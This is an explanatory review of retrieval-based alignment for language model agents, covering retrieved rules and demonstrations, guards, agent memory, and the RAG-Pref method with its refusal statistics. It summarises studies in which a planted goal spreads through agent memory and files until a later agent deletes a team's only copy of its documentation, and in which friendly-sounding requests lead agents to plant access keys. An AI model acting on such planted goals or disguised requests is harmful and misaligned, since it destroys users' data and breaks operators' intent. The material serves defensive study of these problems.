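# Retrieval-based alignment of language model agents: steering, diagnosing and isolating misaligned behaviour

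## How agents retrieve, and what counts as misaligned behaviour

Retrieval-based alignment uses search, rather than retraining, to make a language model behave as its users and operators intend. A developer keeps a collection of rules, examples or past cases, and a program searches it when needed. The results can go to the model or to another program that checks the model's work. The same kind of search can also help an investigator find out why a model misbehaved.

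A language model writes by predicting text piece by piece. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on its prompt, the text it receives before it starts writing. An agent is a language model that can also call tools and take several steps towards a task. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", the ordinary code that assembles prompts, runs tool calls and returns the results to the model. Tools increase the harm a model can do. As Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, an operator can filter a bad sentence before anyone reads it, but not an email that an agent has already sent.

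### From a request to an action

Suppose a user tells a payment agent to request 30 dollars from Daniel. Before the model answers, the harness searches a collection called the store, which here holds a record of a past case, a rule and a note about the user's habits. The user's instruction comes from *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026), but the store and the numbers that follow are only illustrative.

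A separate embedding model has already turned each item into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It now does the same for the request. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three for simplicity, and the request becomes q = (2, 2, 1). Treated as an arrow, q has length √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3.

The search scores each stored item d by cosine similarity, a measure of the angle between two arrows:

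cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers and adds the products. The bottom multiplies the two lengths. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

| Stored item | Embedding d | q · d | Length of d | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past case: user said "send Daniel 30 dollars", agent called the transfer tool | (1, 2, 2) | 8 | 3 | 8/9 ≈ 0.89 |
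| Rule: to collect money from someone, call the request tool, never the transfer tool | (4, 0, 3) | 11 | 5 | 11/15 ≈ 0.73 |
| Note: the user prefers meetings after ten | (2, −2, 1) | 1 | 3 | 1/9 ≈ 0.11 |

Top-k search returns the k items with the highest scores. With k = 2, the past case and the rule both enter the prompt alongside the request. With k = 1, only the past case does, and it shows an agent sending Daniel money. A model that imitates it will pay Daniel when it should have asked him to pay. The search has worked as designed, because the score measures how close two texts are in meaning, as the embedding model represents it, and the request and the past case are both about Daniel and 30 dollars. The score does not measure whether the stored action is the right one to copy. The ranking also depends on small technical choices. Without the division by length, the rule would have come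 first, with a score of 11 to the past case's 8.

The model then writes its next action, such as a call to the request tool. The harness runs the call and adds the result to the prompt, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. Generating a response with retrieved text in the prompt is usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

Working systems add steps around this core. Van Duijn and colleagues recommend cutting documents into overlapping passages of 300 to 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and combining embedding search with keyword search, which is better at exact names and numbers. A slower but more accurate model then re-orders the top hundred results, and six to twelve passages go into the prompt. The agent can also run the search itself, choosing when to search and for what. *A-RAG* (2026) gives an agent both an embedding search, which returns five passages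 by default, and an exact keyword search.

The store can hold records of earlier attempts at tasks instead of documents. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) filled one with complete records of both successes and failures. Their harness turns the current task and the history so far into a query, fetches the closest records and places them in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the head of the model's input. It can do this once at the start or at every step.

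A store can also be built from the agent's own work, in which case it is called agent memory. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into formation, evolution and retrieval. The agent extracts useful information from recent events, merges it with older entries or discards some of them, and searches the result later. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar loop of writing, managing and reading. Classical RAG draws on a fixed source that someone else maintains, although Hu and colleagues concede that the boundary has blurred. The difference matters for alignment because a memory changes with use and may come to hold text that no person has read, whereas an operator can review a rule book once.

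The main alternative to retrieval is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on chosen examples. This changes the weights, so it can affect every later request, including those unrelated to the examples. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) stresses that memory changes behaviour through retrieved text and leaves the weights alone. An operator can correct a stored rule in a minute, delete it, or check afterwards whether it was in the model's prompt. However, the rule has no effect when the search misses it, and the model may ignore it even when the search finds it.

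Ferraz and colleagues compared retrieval with fine-tuning on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played out in text. Qwen 2.5-7B, a model with seven billion weights, completed 29.9% of the held-out tasks unaided, 83.6% with retrieved records in its prompt, and 94.1% after fine-tuning. The held-out tasks closely resemble the training tasks, which favours fine-tuning. On groups of tasks left out of training, fine-tuning the model to use retrieved records improved its performance substantially, so the two methods can work together. These results measure competence rather than safety, but they show that a few retrieved records can change most of what an agent does, for better or worse.

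### Where a search can serve alignment

The most direct way to use retrieved text is to put it in the agent's own prompt. In the payment example, this text could be the rule about the request tool, or a demonstration, which pairs a similar request with the right response for the model to imitate.

A guard is a separate component that checks an agent's inputs and outputs. She et al. place theirs between the model's proposed action and its execution, where it can still stop a transfer or ask the user to confirm it. Such a guard could search for similar past cases before it decides.

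After the agent finishes, an evaluator (often another language model) can judge the transcript, the record of everything the agent did, using earlier judgements of similar transcripts. Investigators can also search the training data, with the bad behaviour as the query, to estimate which training examples made that behaviour more likely. This is called training-data attribution.

The damage a poor search does depends on where the results are used. In the prompt, a badly chosen item can cause the agent to misbehave, as the record of the transfer to Daniel might. In a guard, a poor search lets a bad action through or blocks a good one. In an evaluator, it misinforms developers about the agent's behaviour without changing that behaviour. When developers search the training data, poor results lead them to repair the wrong examples.

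### Three things that studies call misalignment

"Misalignment" has no settled meaning. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that some authors treat it as a property of an agent's goals and others as a property of its behaviour. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues had already drawn a similar distinction in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), between whether an agent behaves as a person wants and whether it is trying to. They also asked whether the goal a model learns in training still matches the intended one in unfamiliar conditions. Experiments on misalignment in language model agents measure at least three different things.

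One kind of misaligned behaviour is harmful compliance, in which an agent carries out a user's harmful request, such as writing and sending a batch of phishing emails. Researchers often measure this by the refusal rate, the share of test requests that the model declines. They also measure how much of the harmful task the agent completes. Li and colleagues cite results from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, on which OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 48 to 55% of the tasks without any trick to get round its training.

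Other studies look at agents that respond to innocent requests with actions that go against the user's intent or the operator's rules. In an example from She and colleagues, an agent told to "request 30 dollars" sends 30 dollars instead. They also count an agent that picks the right tool but fills in details with no basis in the conversation, and one that guesses what a vague instruction means, such as paying pending payment requests when told to "handle" them.

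Whether honest errors of this sort count as misalignment is in dispute. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), evaluators read the agent's written reasoning and record a mistake instead if the harm came from a slip in pursuit of a harmless goal. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise reserves "misalignment" for cases where a system knowingly causes harm against its developers' intent, though it defines "knowingly" broadly. The distinction is little comfort to a user whose money has gone to Daniel, but it matters a lot for the remedy, since a more capable model may stop making slips without its intentions improving.

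The remaining category is harmful dispositions or goals in the model itself. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, call an agent misaligned when it works towards something that its operator or user never asked for and would reject. In one of their scenarios, an agent regards a folder of a team's documentation as a danger and wants it deleted, but has no tool for deleting files, so it writes the goal into its memory. A later agent, with an ordinary prompt and an unrelated task, reads the note and deletes the folder, which was the team's only copy. Das and colleagues had to plant the goal through the first agent's system prompt, because current models do not generally pursue such goals unprompted. The experiment therefore shows what a model with such a goal could do, but not how often one would arise. The second agent had no bad goal of its own, but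 acted against its user's intent because of the note. A single run can therefore contain two kinds of misalignment, with one causing the other.

A result about one kind of misaligned behaviour does not establish a result about another, and sometimes a change that reduces one kind makes another worse. For example, making an agent follow instructions more literally could fix errors like the transfer to Daniel, where the agent fails to do what the user asked, but worsen harmful compliance, where it does what the user asked. An agent with a bad goal but no present means of acting on it, like the first agent in the folder scenario, could pass tests for both.

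Li and colleagues also provide some direct evidence. They ran twelve models on four safety benchmarks, which covered harmful requests, malicious instructions hidden in the data an agent reads, and the pursuit of a target at the expense of rules, and tested whether the benchmarks ranked the models alike. Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings show no agreement and 1 when they are identical, was 0.10 (p = 0.94), no more agreement than chance would produce. Twelve models is a small sample, and failing to find agreement does not prove that none exists. The benchmarks also did not test for deception or resistance to human control, so for hidden goals the case rests on the argument above. Still, to interpret a claim that retrieval "reduces misalignment", readers need to know which kind the study measured, and how.

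### Two senses of isolating

Isolating misaligned behaviour can mean finding the component that caused it, by changing one part of the system and keeping everything else the same. For retrieval, the natural comparison is with a no-retrieval baseline, where the same model gets the same input but retrieves nothing. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, tested models on their own, then as agents that could search Wikipedia, then as agents with access to the open web. Refusal rates generally fell once the models could search. However, the models gained agent software at the same time as search, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effects of the two. Das and colleagues ran a tighter check on their own set-up. When they removed only the planted goal from the first agent's prompt, no later agent carried it out, which traces the misaligned behaviour to that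 prompt.

Isolating a component can also mean cutting it off so that it can do no more harm. Das and colleagues also tried this, on 156 pairings of a scenario with a model. With no defence, the planted goal passed through memory and into a later agent's actions in 71% of runs. Using a language model to audit each memory entry reduced this to 34%. Removing the memory tool reduced it only to 11%, because the agents could still write files. In 74% of sessions they put the goal in a file instead, and some later agents found it there.

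A correct diagnosis does not guarantee a complete fix. Memory was the main channel in these runs, but closing it left a smaller one open. An operator can also stop a harm by switching off a tool without learning why the agent misused it. In either case, cutting off the memory or tool removes its benefits. When Yu and colleagues put factual questions to Llama 3.2, a small open model from Meta, its answers scored 2.15 on a five-point scale without retrieval and 2.95 with Wikipedia. An operator who removes the search to restore the model's refusals loses that improvement.

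## Steering an agent with retrieved rules and demonstrations

In the simplest form of steering by retrieval, an operator writes or collects guidance, and the harness puts the items that fit the current case into the agent's prompt. The method relies on language models' tendency to follow instructions and continue patterns in their prompts.

The guidance can be a rule, like the payment agent's rule about the request tool, or a demonstration, such as an earlier request with the correct call to that tool. A rule can cover cases that nobody has recorded, but the model has to work out how to apply it. A demonstration needs less interpretation, though the model may copy the wrong feature of it. *TrustAgent* (Hua, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares the choice to statutes versus case law. Its agent was given written rules because there were still few good records of agent actions with comments on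 their safety.

Rules can also be harder to retrieve than demonstrations. A new request usually resembles earlier requests, so a search for demonstrations can compare request with request. But a rule may look nothing like the request it governs. A search based on "Pay my rent" could easily miss the rule "do not overdraw the account", because the two share no important words and are only loosely related in meaning.

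### What the search adds to a good set of examples

Early tests of demonstrations used chat models rather than agents, but they help show how much of the benefit comes from the search and how much from the examples themselves. Han (2023), in *In-Context Alignment*, started with the 13-billion-weight version of Llama-2 before Meta trained it to follow instructions. Such a base model only continues text, so it may answer a question with a list of similar questions. Han took 9,716 user prompts from a public collection and paired each with a response from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. For each new prompt, the program found the closest stored prompts and added them, with their responses, to the model's input, up to a limit of 3,000 tokens. It skipped any pair longer than 500 tokens, and on average 9.4 pairs fitted.

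GPT-4 then judged the model's answers to 300 test prompts against those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Llama-2 won 11.4% of the comparisons with no examples and 78.4% with retrieved ones. With random pairs from the same store, it won 62.9%. Of the 67-point gain, 51.5 points therefore came from having examples at all and 15.5 from choosing relevant ones. Presumably a question-and-answer pair on any subject shows a base model that it is supposed to answer.

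Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, asked whether a few fixed examples could do better. They had compared Llama-2's trained chat model with its base version and found that both ranked the same token first at 77.7% of positions. The largest differences were mostly in greetings, linking words and safety disclaimers. If chat training mainly changes style, a few examples in the right style might have much the same effect. Their method, URIAL, opens the prompt with a description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, followed by three fixed examples in a friendly, structured style. In one example, a user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the response comforts the user, explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests something better.

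*RIDE* (Hua, Qu and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the comparison with different examples and a different judge. Both studies tested the base version of Llama-2-7B on a collection of ordinary and harmful prompts, and language models scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the average score over six qualities, including safety, and the score for safety alone.

| Examples in the prompt | 2023 test, average | 2023 test, safety | 2025 test, average | 2025 test, safety |
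|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.90 | 1.57 | 2.98 | 2.24 |
| Fixed, in a plain style | 3.18 | 1.97 | 3.31 | 2.55 |
| Retrieved | 3.72 | 2.17 | 3.38 | 2.75 |
| URIAL's three fixed examples | 4.33 | 4.29 | 4.15 | 4.42 |

Retrieved examples scored higher than plain fixed ones in both tests, but lower than URIAL. In the 2025 test, the plain and retrieved examples came from the same pool, and retrieval raised the score by only 0.07 points. The pool was small and held only pre-selected examples, so retrieval could improve little on the fixed ones. In the 2023 test, retrieval drew on 800,000 pairs with longer responses, and some of its larger gain may be due to better examples.

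URIAL's lead does not prove that fixed examples are better than retrieved ones, because its examples were also better written, they came with instructions, and one of them dealt with a harmful request. A fairer test would retrieve from a store of examples written to the same standard.

The gap is widest on safety, and a case from Han suggests why. A user asked the model for a brutal "roast" with swearing. The two closest stored prompts asked for a dirty joke and for the materials needed to curse someone, and GPT-3.5 had refused both. The next three, including one that asked the model to act as a Linux terminal, were harmless and had ordinary answers. With these five examples in its prompt, the model refused in some runs and insulted the user in others. Han conjectures that the mixture of refusals and answers caused the inconsistency.

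Hua, Qu and colleagues selected examples by their effect instead of their similarity. They defined the value impact of an example c on a quality v, such as safety, as

value impact = average over test prompts q of [v(answer to q with c) − v(answer to q without c)]

This directly measures whether the example improves the answer, which cosine similarity does not. One example, in which the assistant refuses to write insults about a classmate and suggests talking to a teacher, raised safety by 1.95 points. Another, on making coffee, raised clarity by 0.85 and safety by 0.01. The best set for the mixed test prompts combined two informative examples with one refusal. On Llama-2-7B, it scored higher for safety than a set of three informative examples (4.45 against 2.81) but slightly lower for helpfulness (3.95 against 4.09).

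This careful selection mattered less than how the examples were written. When the team rewrote randomly chosen examples in the same styles, the average value impact of the final set fell only from 1.53 to 1.43. However, language models did all the scoring, and they may favour the polished style that the rewriting produced.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to agents. An agent normally runs on a model already trained to follow instructions, so it should gain less from examples that only show it how to answer. That leaves retrieval to supply information about the particular case. Lin and colleagues also warn that training may still be necessary for interactive agents, coding and mathematics.

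### How many examples, and in what order

Adding examples can improve one quality while worsening others. When Lin and colleagues went from three examples to eight on Llama-2-7B, the safety score rose from 4.29 to 4.97, but the scores for the other five qualities fell. One of the five extra examples was about safety, so the improvement may be due more to that example than to the larger number of examples.

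A larger model needed fewer examples. With URIAL's instructions and a single example about renewable energy, Llama-2-70B scored 4.88 for safety, compared with 1.50 without either. That example could hardly have taught the model to refuse harmful requests, so the instructions probably account for most of the improvement. The smaller Llama-2-7B scored only 2.24 in the 2025 test with the same instructions and no examples. The two results come from different judges, but they suggest that a stronger model can follow a stated rule, while a weaker one needs examples of the rule being applied.

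Han put the least relevant example first and the most relevant last, next to the user's prompt, but did not test other arrangements. *Take Off the Training Wheels! Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the model's predictions for each token with and without examples in the prompt, to see which part of the response the examples influence. The predictions differed most at the start of the response and became similar later. The model seems able to continue without the examples once it has begun an answer in the right way.

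They turned this observation into a method called progressive in-context alignment. The model generates the first ten tokens of its response with the examples in its context, and the rest without them. To preserve some of the examples' influence, the method saves the model's internal state at the boundary between request and response, and reuses it after removing the examples. The paper reports that this is 5.45 times faster than keeping the examples throughout. These tests again used chat answers, but an agent begins a new response at every step, so it may need the examples again each time.

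Fixed examples save compute too, because the harness can process them once and reuse the result for every request, whereas retrieved examples change each time.

### Fetching rules as the plan develops

Fixed guidance works only while it fits in the prompt. *Align on the Fly* (2023) describes a store of 957,778 rules, far too many for any prompt, so a program retrieved the relevant ones. Nearly all the rules are Chinese laws and regulations, but about 4,000 are moral rules from school textbooks, professional codes and a database of social norms. When a question named a province, the program searched only national laws and that province's laws. Similarity alone would have given a high score to another province's law on the same subject, even though that law would not apply.

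The tests were multiple-choice questions, so they measured whether a model could identify what a norm requires, not whether it would comply. On 1,706 questions related to China's national judicial examination, retrieved laws raised GPT-4's accuracy from 57.2% to 62.3% but lowered Llama-2-Chat-7B's from 31.5% to 28.4%. The textbook rules helped the models less than the laws did. On 741 questions about basic morality, six of the 15 models did slightly worse with retrieved rules, perhaps because they already knew most of what the rules covered.

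The researchers also had 411 questions that GPT-4 had written from particular laws in the store. They could supply the exact law behind each question, which let them separate failures of the search from failures of the model. GPT-4 scored 84.4% with no laws, 94.7% with retrieved laws and 97.8% with the exact law, so imperfect search lowered its score by about three points. Llama-2-Chat-7B scored 60.6%, 63.0% and 64.5%. This smaller model gained less than four points even with the exact law, so it made little use of the law it was given.

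Hua, Yang and colleagues applied retrieved rules to an agent. They collected safety regulations for housekeeping, finance, medicine, food and chemistry from official guides and other published advice, and added rules that GPT-4 wrote and people checked. Before each step of the plan, the program searches this collection using the user's instruction and the plan so far, and puts the five closest regulations in the prompt. Repeating the search matters because the relevant rule can change between steps. For example, an agent that has been reading a bank balance may need the rule about overdrafts only when it starts a transfer.

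The store also includes Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, such as the law that a robot may not harm a human being. The team concedes that these laws are too abstract to guide an agent in a specific situation, since "harm" can be interpreted in many ways. A rule such as "use drug interaction checkers and review the patient's medication history" gives the agent specific actions to take.

They tested the agent on 70 cases across the five domains, with GPT-4 simulating the tools so that no real harm could result. GPT-4 also scored each run for safety, from 0 (a severe risk is likely) to 3 (certainly no risk). The full system adds an inspector, a second model that compares each planned action with the retrieved rules and sends unsafe ones back for revision. They also tested the retrieved rules and the inspector separately, but only on the medical cases.

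| Model | Neither | Retrieved rules in the prompt | Inspector only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.65 | 2.94 | 2.40 |
| Claude 2 | 1.33 | 2.56 | 2.43 |
| Claude Instant | 1.73 | 2.46 | 2.60 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.76 | 1.75 | 2.04 |
| Mixtral | 0.85 | 1.76 | 2.30 |

Retrieved rules raised every model's safety score. Helpfulness also rose for all but Mixtral, so the agents did not become safer just by doing less. Most took more steps, possibly because they were making extra checks. The two models with the lowest initial scores gained more from the inspector, which again suggests that weaker models struggle to apply rules on their own.

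The team also trained GPT-3.5 on the regulations and on the inspector's comments, without putting rules in the prompt. They report no significant change, although the safety score fell in four of the five domains. They had little training data, so this is a weak test of fine-tuning, but it shows that a store of rules can be useful before an operator has enough examples to train on.

These results show that relevant rules helped these agents, which ran on models from 2023 and earlier, but not how much the search contributed, because the team did not compare the five retrieved regulations with five random ones. In Han's chat experiments, random examples produced most of the gain, and a few general reminders to be careful might do the same here. The medical cases are only some of the 70 cases, and the same model simulated the tools and judged the outcome.

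### Good examples from the wrong context

The harmful examples so far were irrelevant or badly written, but an example can also be correct, well written and similar to the request, and still be wrong for it. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in training. They fine-tuned four small open models on advice that was sound in its own setting, then asked them about settings where the same advice would be wrong.

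Llama-3-8B was trained on 1,000 examples about keeping and sharing data. One example recommends that a wildlife survey keep its raw recordings because faint calls may become identifiable later. After this training, the model was asked about a smart-home service that picks up background sounds. Its answer recommended keeping the raw recordings and noted that the noise could reveal when people were at home. Before this training, its answer had recommended asking for explicit consent.

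A language model scored each answer out of 100, and scores of at least 70 counted as misaligned. On privacy questions, the share of misaligned answers rose after training from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. In another test, models learned from examples about selecting animals by sex for breeding, then answered questions about gender equality. Their share of misaligned answers rose from at most 3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. The misalignment mostly stayed within the matching subject, so general alignment tests would probably miss it.

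The models seem to have treated the two settings as similar. Before training, they already represented the training and test questions similarly, and training shifted both representations in similar directions. Reducing this similarity during training lowered misalignment in most settings. Rewording the test questions also lowered misalignment, but not to its original level, so shared vocabulary was only part of the cause.

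Two remedies did not change the trained weights. The first, a general instruction to distinguish carefully between contexts, reduced misaligned privacy answers by up to six percentage points but sometimes increased misalignment on the other subjects. The instruction was as abstract as Asimov's laws, naming no subject or action. The second, giving the model between two and 32 good examples from the affected subject, worked much better and almost eliminated the misalignment, except in Llama-3-8B's answers about gender equality.

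The team gave each question a different set of examples but does not describe choosing them by similarity. It also knew in advance which subject the training had damaged, which an operator usually would not. Bakman and colleagues regard this lack of knowledge as the main practical obstacle. Retrieval might partly overcome it, because a store that covers many subjects can supply examples for whichever one the user raises. The search would still have to distinguish between subjects. An embedding model could place the wildlife survey close to the smart-home service, for much the same reason that the trained models confused them, and the search would then return advice that should not carry over.

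Bad examples pose a different risk, called emergent misalignment, in which training on bad responses about one narrow subject makes a model misbehave on many others. Bakman and colleagues contrast this with their own finding, context confusion. If both effects also arise from demonstrations in a prompt, they call for different precautions, because a good demonstration could cause harm in a neighbouring subject, while a bad one could cause harm in almost any subject. Bakman and colleagues did not put bad examples, or good ones from the wrong subject, into the prompt, so their experiments don't show how far either effect carries over from training to retrieval.

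An operator can still take precautions against both. Before a demonstration enters the store, someone should check that its response was right in its original setting, especially if it comes from the agent's own memory, where unsafe lessons can accumulate. The operator can also label each item with its setting, such as "research data" or "customer data", so that the harness can filter by setting before it ranks by similarity, as *Align on the Fly* does with provinces. The operator can also test an item's value impact, provided that the test prompts include neighbouring subjects where the demonstrated response would be wrong. An example that improves answers about wildlife surveys but worsens answers about smart homes can then stay in the store, with a label that keeps it away from questions about smart homes.

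## Steering with paired examples of good and bad responses

A bad example can mislead an agent that imitates it, but it may be useful if the prompt labels it as something to avoid. A good example shows one acceptable response but not which responses would be unacceptable. If a payment agent has to collect 30 dollars from Daniel, its prompt could include one past case in which an agent called the request tool and another in which an agent called the transfer tool by mistake. The difference between the two cases shows that the agent should collect money with the request tool rather than the transfer tool.

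However, whether a response is good or bad depends on the request. An agent should call the transfer tool when the user wants to send money, but not when the user wants to collect it. If an operator labels every transfer "bad", the agent may refuse to send money even when the user asks it to.

### How RAG-Pref builds the prompt

Halloran (2025) introduced one such method, RAG-Pref (retrieval-augmented generation for preference alignment), in *MCP Safety Training*. *Leveraging RAG for Training-Free Alignment of LLMs* (2026) presents a later version with more comparisons.

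The operator fills one store with preferred examples and another with dispreferred ones. When a request arrives, a program searches each store for the k examples closest to it (k was 2 in the 2026 safety tests). The harness then puts both groups into the system prompt under separate headings, with an instruction to follow the preferred examples as closely as possible and avoid responding like the dispreferred ones.

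RAG-Pref ranks items by the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between their vectors instead of by cosine similarity. Both measures give the same ranking when all the vectors have the same magnitude.

Because the program searches the stores separately, the good and bad examples need not answer the same request. In Halloran's safety tests, the preferred store held harmless file tasks and the dispreferred store held attacks. A model that receives a new attack therefore sees similar harmless tasks and similar attacks, with the attacks marked as things to avoid. This may work more by helping the model recognize what kind of request it has received than by showing it a better answer.

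### Requests that sound harmless

These "falsely benign attacks", as Halloran calls them, are friendly or neutrally worded requests for tool actions that would harm the user. For example, a casual request to add an access key to a settings file could let an outsider into the computer. Models whose safety training relies on suspicious wording have difficulty refusing such requests. In earlier experiments that Halloran cites, Llama-3.3-70B refused an attack containing an openly harmful phrase but carried out the same attack without the phrase.

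The requests involve ten tools for reading, editing, moving and searching files. An agent reaches these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic for connecting models to tools and data. Halloran began with a public catalogue of 291,161 known software vulnerabilities and narrowed it to 1,150 attacks that an agent could carry out with the ten tools. GPT-4o then turned each attack into a friendly request. Of these requests, 1,035 were for training or retrieval and 115 for testing. Halloran also had Claude generate 1,035 harmless requests and checked them by hand.

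The test attacks have the same source, tools and writer as the stored ones, so the search can probably find a close match for most of them. It might not find one for an attack that has a different style or uses different tools.

### How far refusals rose

*Leveraging RAG for Training-Free Alignment of LLMs* compares RAG-Pref with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of fine-tuning. DPO trains a model on pairs of responses to the same request, one good and one bad. It makes the good response more likely relative to the bad one, compared with the model's original probabilities. For attacks, Halloran used a fixed refusal as the good response and carrying out the attack as the bad one.

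The tests covered five open models with 1 billion to 14 billion weights. Each model answered each of the 115 attacks ten times, giving 1,150 responses per setting. A small classifier trained to recognise refusals judged each response, and a larger language model checked those not marked as refusals. The score is the share of responses that are refusals, so it measures harmful compliance only indirectly. A harmless response based on a misreading of the attack still counts as a failure to refuse.

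Without help, the models refused 14 to 35% of the time. Neither DPO nor a safety-focused variant of it brought any model above 47%. RAG-Pref raised every model's refusal rate, but by very different amounts. Llama-3.1-8B went from 35% to 95%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, went from 16% to 64%, compared with only 18% under DPO. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, reached just 28%, slightly below its 31% with DPO. Small models may have trouble using the contrast between good and bad examples, much as Llama-2-Chat-7B made little use of the exact law when given it.

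Ordinary RAG, which retrieves only preferred examples, lowered the refusal rates of Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Other studies have also found that retrieval can weaken refusals, but here the contents of the store may explain the drop. In Halloran's set-up, the preferred store contains harmless requests, so ordinary RAG prompts the model to imitate answers to such requests. If the 2026 tests used the same stores, the ordinary RAG prompt never showed the model when to refuse. A fairer comparison would put attacks with suitable refusals in the preferred store, to separate the effect of bad examples from the effect of having any example about attacks.

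Halloran's 2025 comparisons also lack a test with randomly chosen pairs. Any two attacks labelled "dispreferred" in the prompt might make a model more likely to refuse any request, whether or not it resembles them.

With only 115 test requests, chance alone could move the results by several points. For a refusal rate p measured on n requests, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

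With n = 115, the number of requests, the margin of error is about 8.7 percentage points at a rate of 35% and 4.0 points at 95%. Using the number of responses instead, n = 1,150, would shrink the margin at 35% to 2.8 points, but this assumes that ten answers to the same request are as informative as answers to ten different requests. If a model reliably refuses some requests and reliably accepts others, repeating them adds little information. The true margin at 35% is therefore between 2.8 and 8.7 points.

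Llama-3.1-8B's 60-point rise is far too large to be chance, but smaller differences are less certain. DPO and RAG-Pref together brought the 14-billion-parameter model to 68%, four points above RAG-Pref alone, and Llama-3.2-1B's results with RAG-Pref and with DPO differ by only three points. Comparing the methods request by request could detect smaller effects, since both faced the same attacks. The margin of error also covers only the chance variation from sampling 115 requests of this kind, so it doesn't show how the method would do against other kinds of attack.

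### Refusing once and refusing every time

An average refusal rate can hide a serious weakness, because models choose their words partly at random and may refuse an attack once and accept it the next time. Halloran therefore also calculated a strict refusal rate:

average refusal = responses that refuse ÷ all responses

strict refusal = requests that the model refuses all ten times ÷ all requests

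The majority rate counts a request as refused if more than half of the responses refuse it. With RAG-Pref, the 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model had an average rate of 64.3% and a majority rate of 66.1%, but a strict rate of only 19.3%, meaning that for about four-fifths of the attacks, at least one of the ten responses did not refuse.

If the model had the same 64.3% chance of refusing every attack, it would refuse ten times in a row with probability 0.643¹⁰, or about 1.2%. The actual strict rate is 16 times higher, so the model must refuse some attacks quite reliably and others much less often. This variation supports using the wider margin of error above.

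Llama-3.1-8B did much better. Its strict rate rose from 23.8% to 73.4% with RAG-Pref, and to 79.8% with DPO and RAG-Pref together. On average, the combined methods refused 97% of the time, or all but about one in 33 responses, but roughly one attack in five got through at least once in ten attempts.

Which rate matters depends on the attacker. The average rate describes a single attempt against a single agent. The strict rate better describes an attacker who can retry, or who posts an attack online where many agents may read it. Strict rates are comparable only when the number of attempts is the same, because each extra attempt gives the model another chance to fail.

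In the 2025 results, the average strict refusal rate is 8.5% for the original models and 6.7% after DPO, which is hard to reconcile with the 87% average improvement from DPO that Halloran also reports. The strict rates for individual models also match fractions of 109 rather than 115 (80 out of 109 is 73.4%, for example), so the analysis seems to have left out six requests. Neither problem changes the large gap between strict and average refusal.

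### The cost of training and of searching

The main practical argument for RAG-Pref in *Leveraging RAG for Training-Free Alignment of LLMs* is that it takes little time to set up. The table gives the time each method took with the 14-billion-weight model on one graphics processor. OPAD, which also needs no training, steers the model towards a written principle by adjusting its choice of tokens as it generates text.

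| Method | Preparation | Running the test | Memory per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 13.3 hours | 1.4 hours | 1.3 GB |
| RAG-Pref | about 6 seconds | 1.8 hours | 1.7 GB |
| OPAD | none | 5.4 hours | 7.2 GB |

RAG-Pref spends its six seconds embedding the examples, which someone still has to collect and label, as with DPO. It also lengthens every prompt, which made the test take 0.4 hours longer than with DPO. After about 33 runs of the test (13.3 ÷ 0.4), this extra time would equal DPO's training time. A busy agent would soon pass that point, so for heavy use the stronger argument for retrieval is that an operator can quickly add a newly discovered attack to the store.

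The two methods can also work together. Halloran found that RAG-Pref helped models that had already been trained with DPO on the same examples. The examples contained nothing new for these models, and Halloran suggests that they acted as a reminder of the earlier training. In the 2026 tests, fine-tuning alone multiplied refusal rates by an average of 1.5, and fine-tuning with RAG-Pref multiplied them by 3.7.

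Halloran trained Llama-3.2-1B with ten versions of DPO's training objective, and the standard one gave the most refusals. Training the 14-billion-weight model for longer made little difference. Neither check varied the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights, so DPO might still do better with different settings.

### What the information theorem proves

The 2026 paper supports the use of bad examples with a theorem from information theory. Let X be the request, Y the model's response, W the good examples and L the bad ones. The entropy H(Y | X) measures how uncertain the response is when the request is known. It is zero if the model always gives the same response to a given request, and rises as the probability spreads over more responses.

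Mutual information, written I, is the average drop in entropy that comes from learning something else. The paper defines the reduction from ordinary RAG as I(Y; W | X), the amount that the good examples reveal about the response. Adding the bad examples gives

reduction from RAG-Pref = I(Y; W | X) + I(Y; L | X, W)

The last term is the "contrastive information", the information that the bad examples add to the good ones. Mutual information is never negative, so the reduction from RAG-Pref is at least as large as that from ordinary RAG. It is larger whenever the bad examples add any information.

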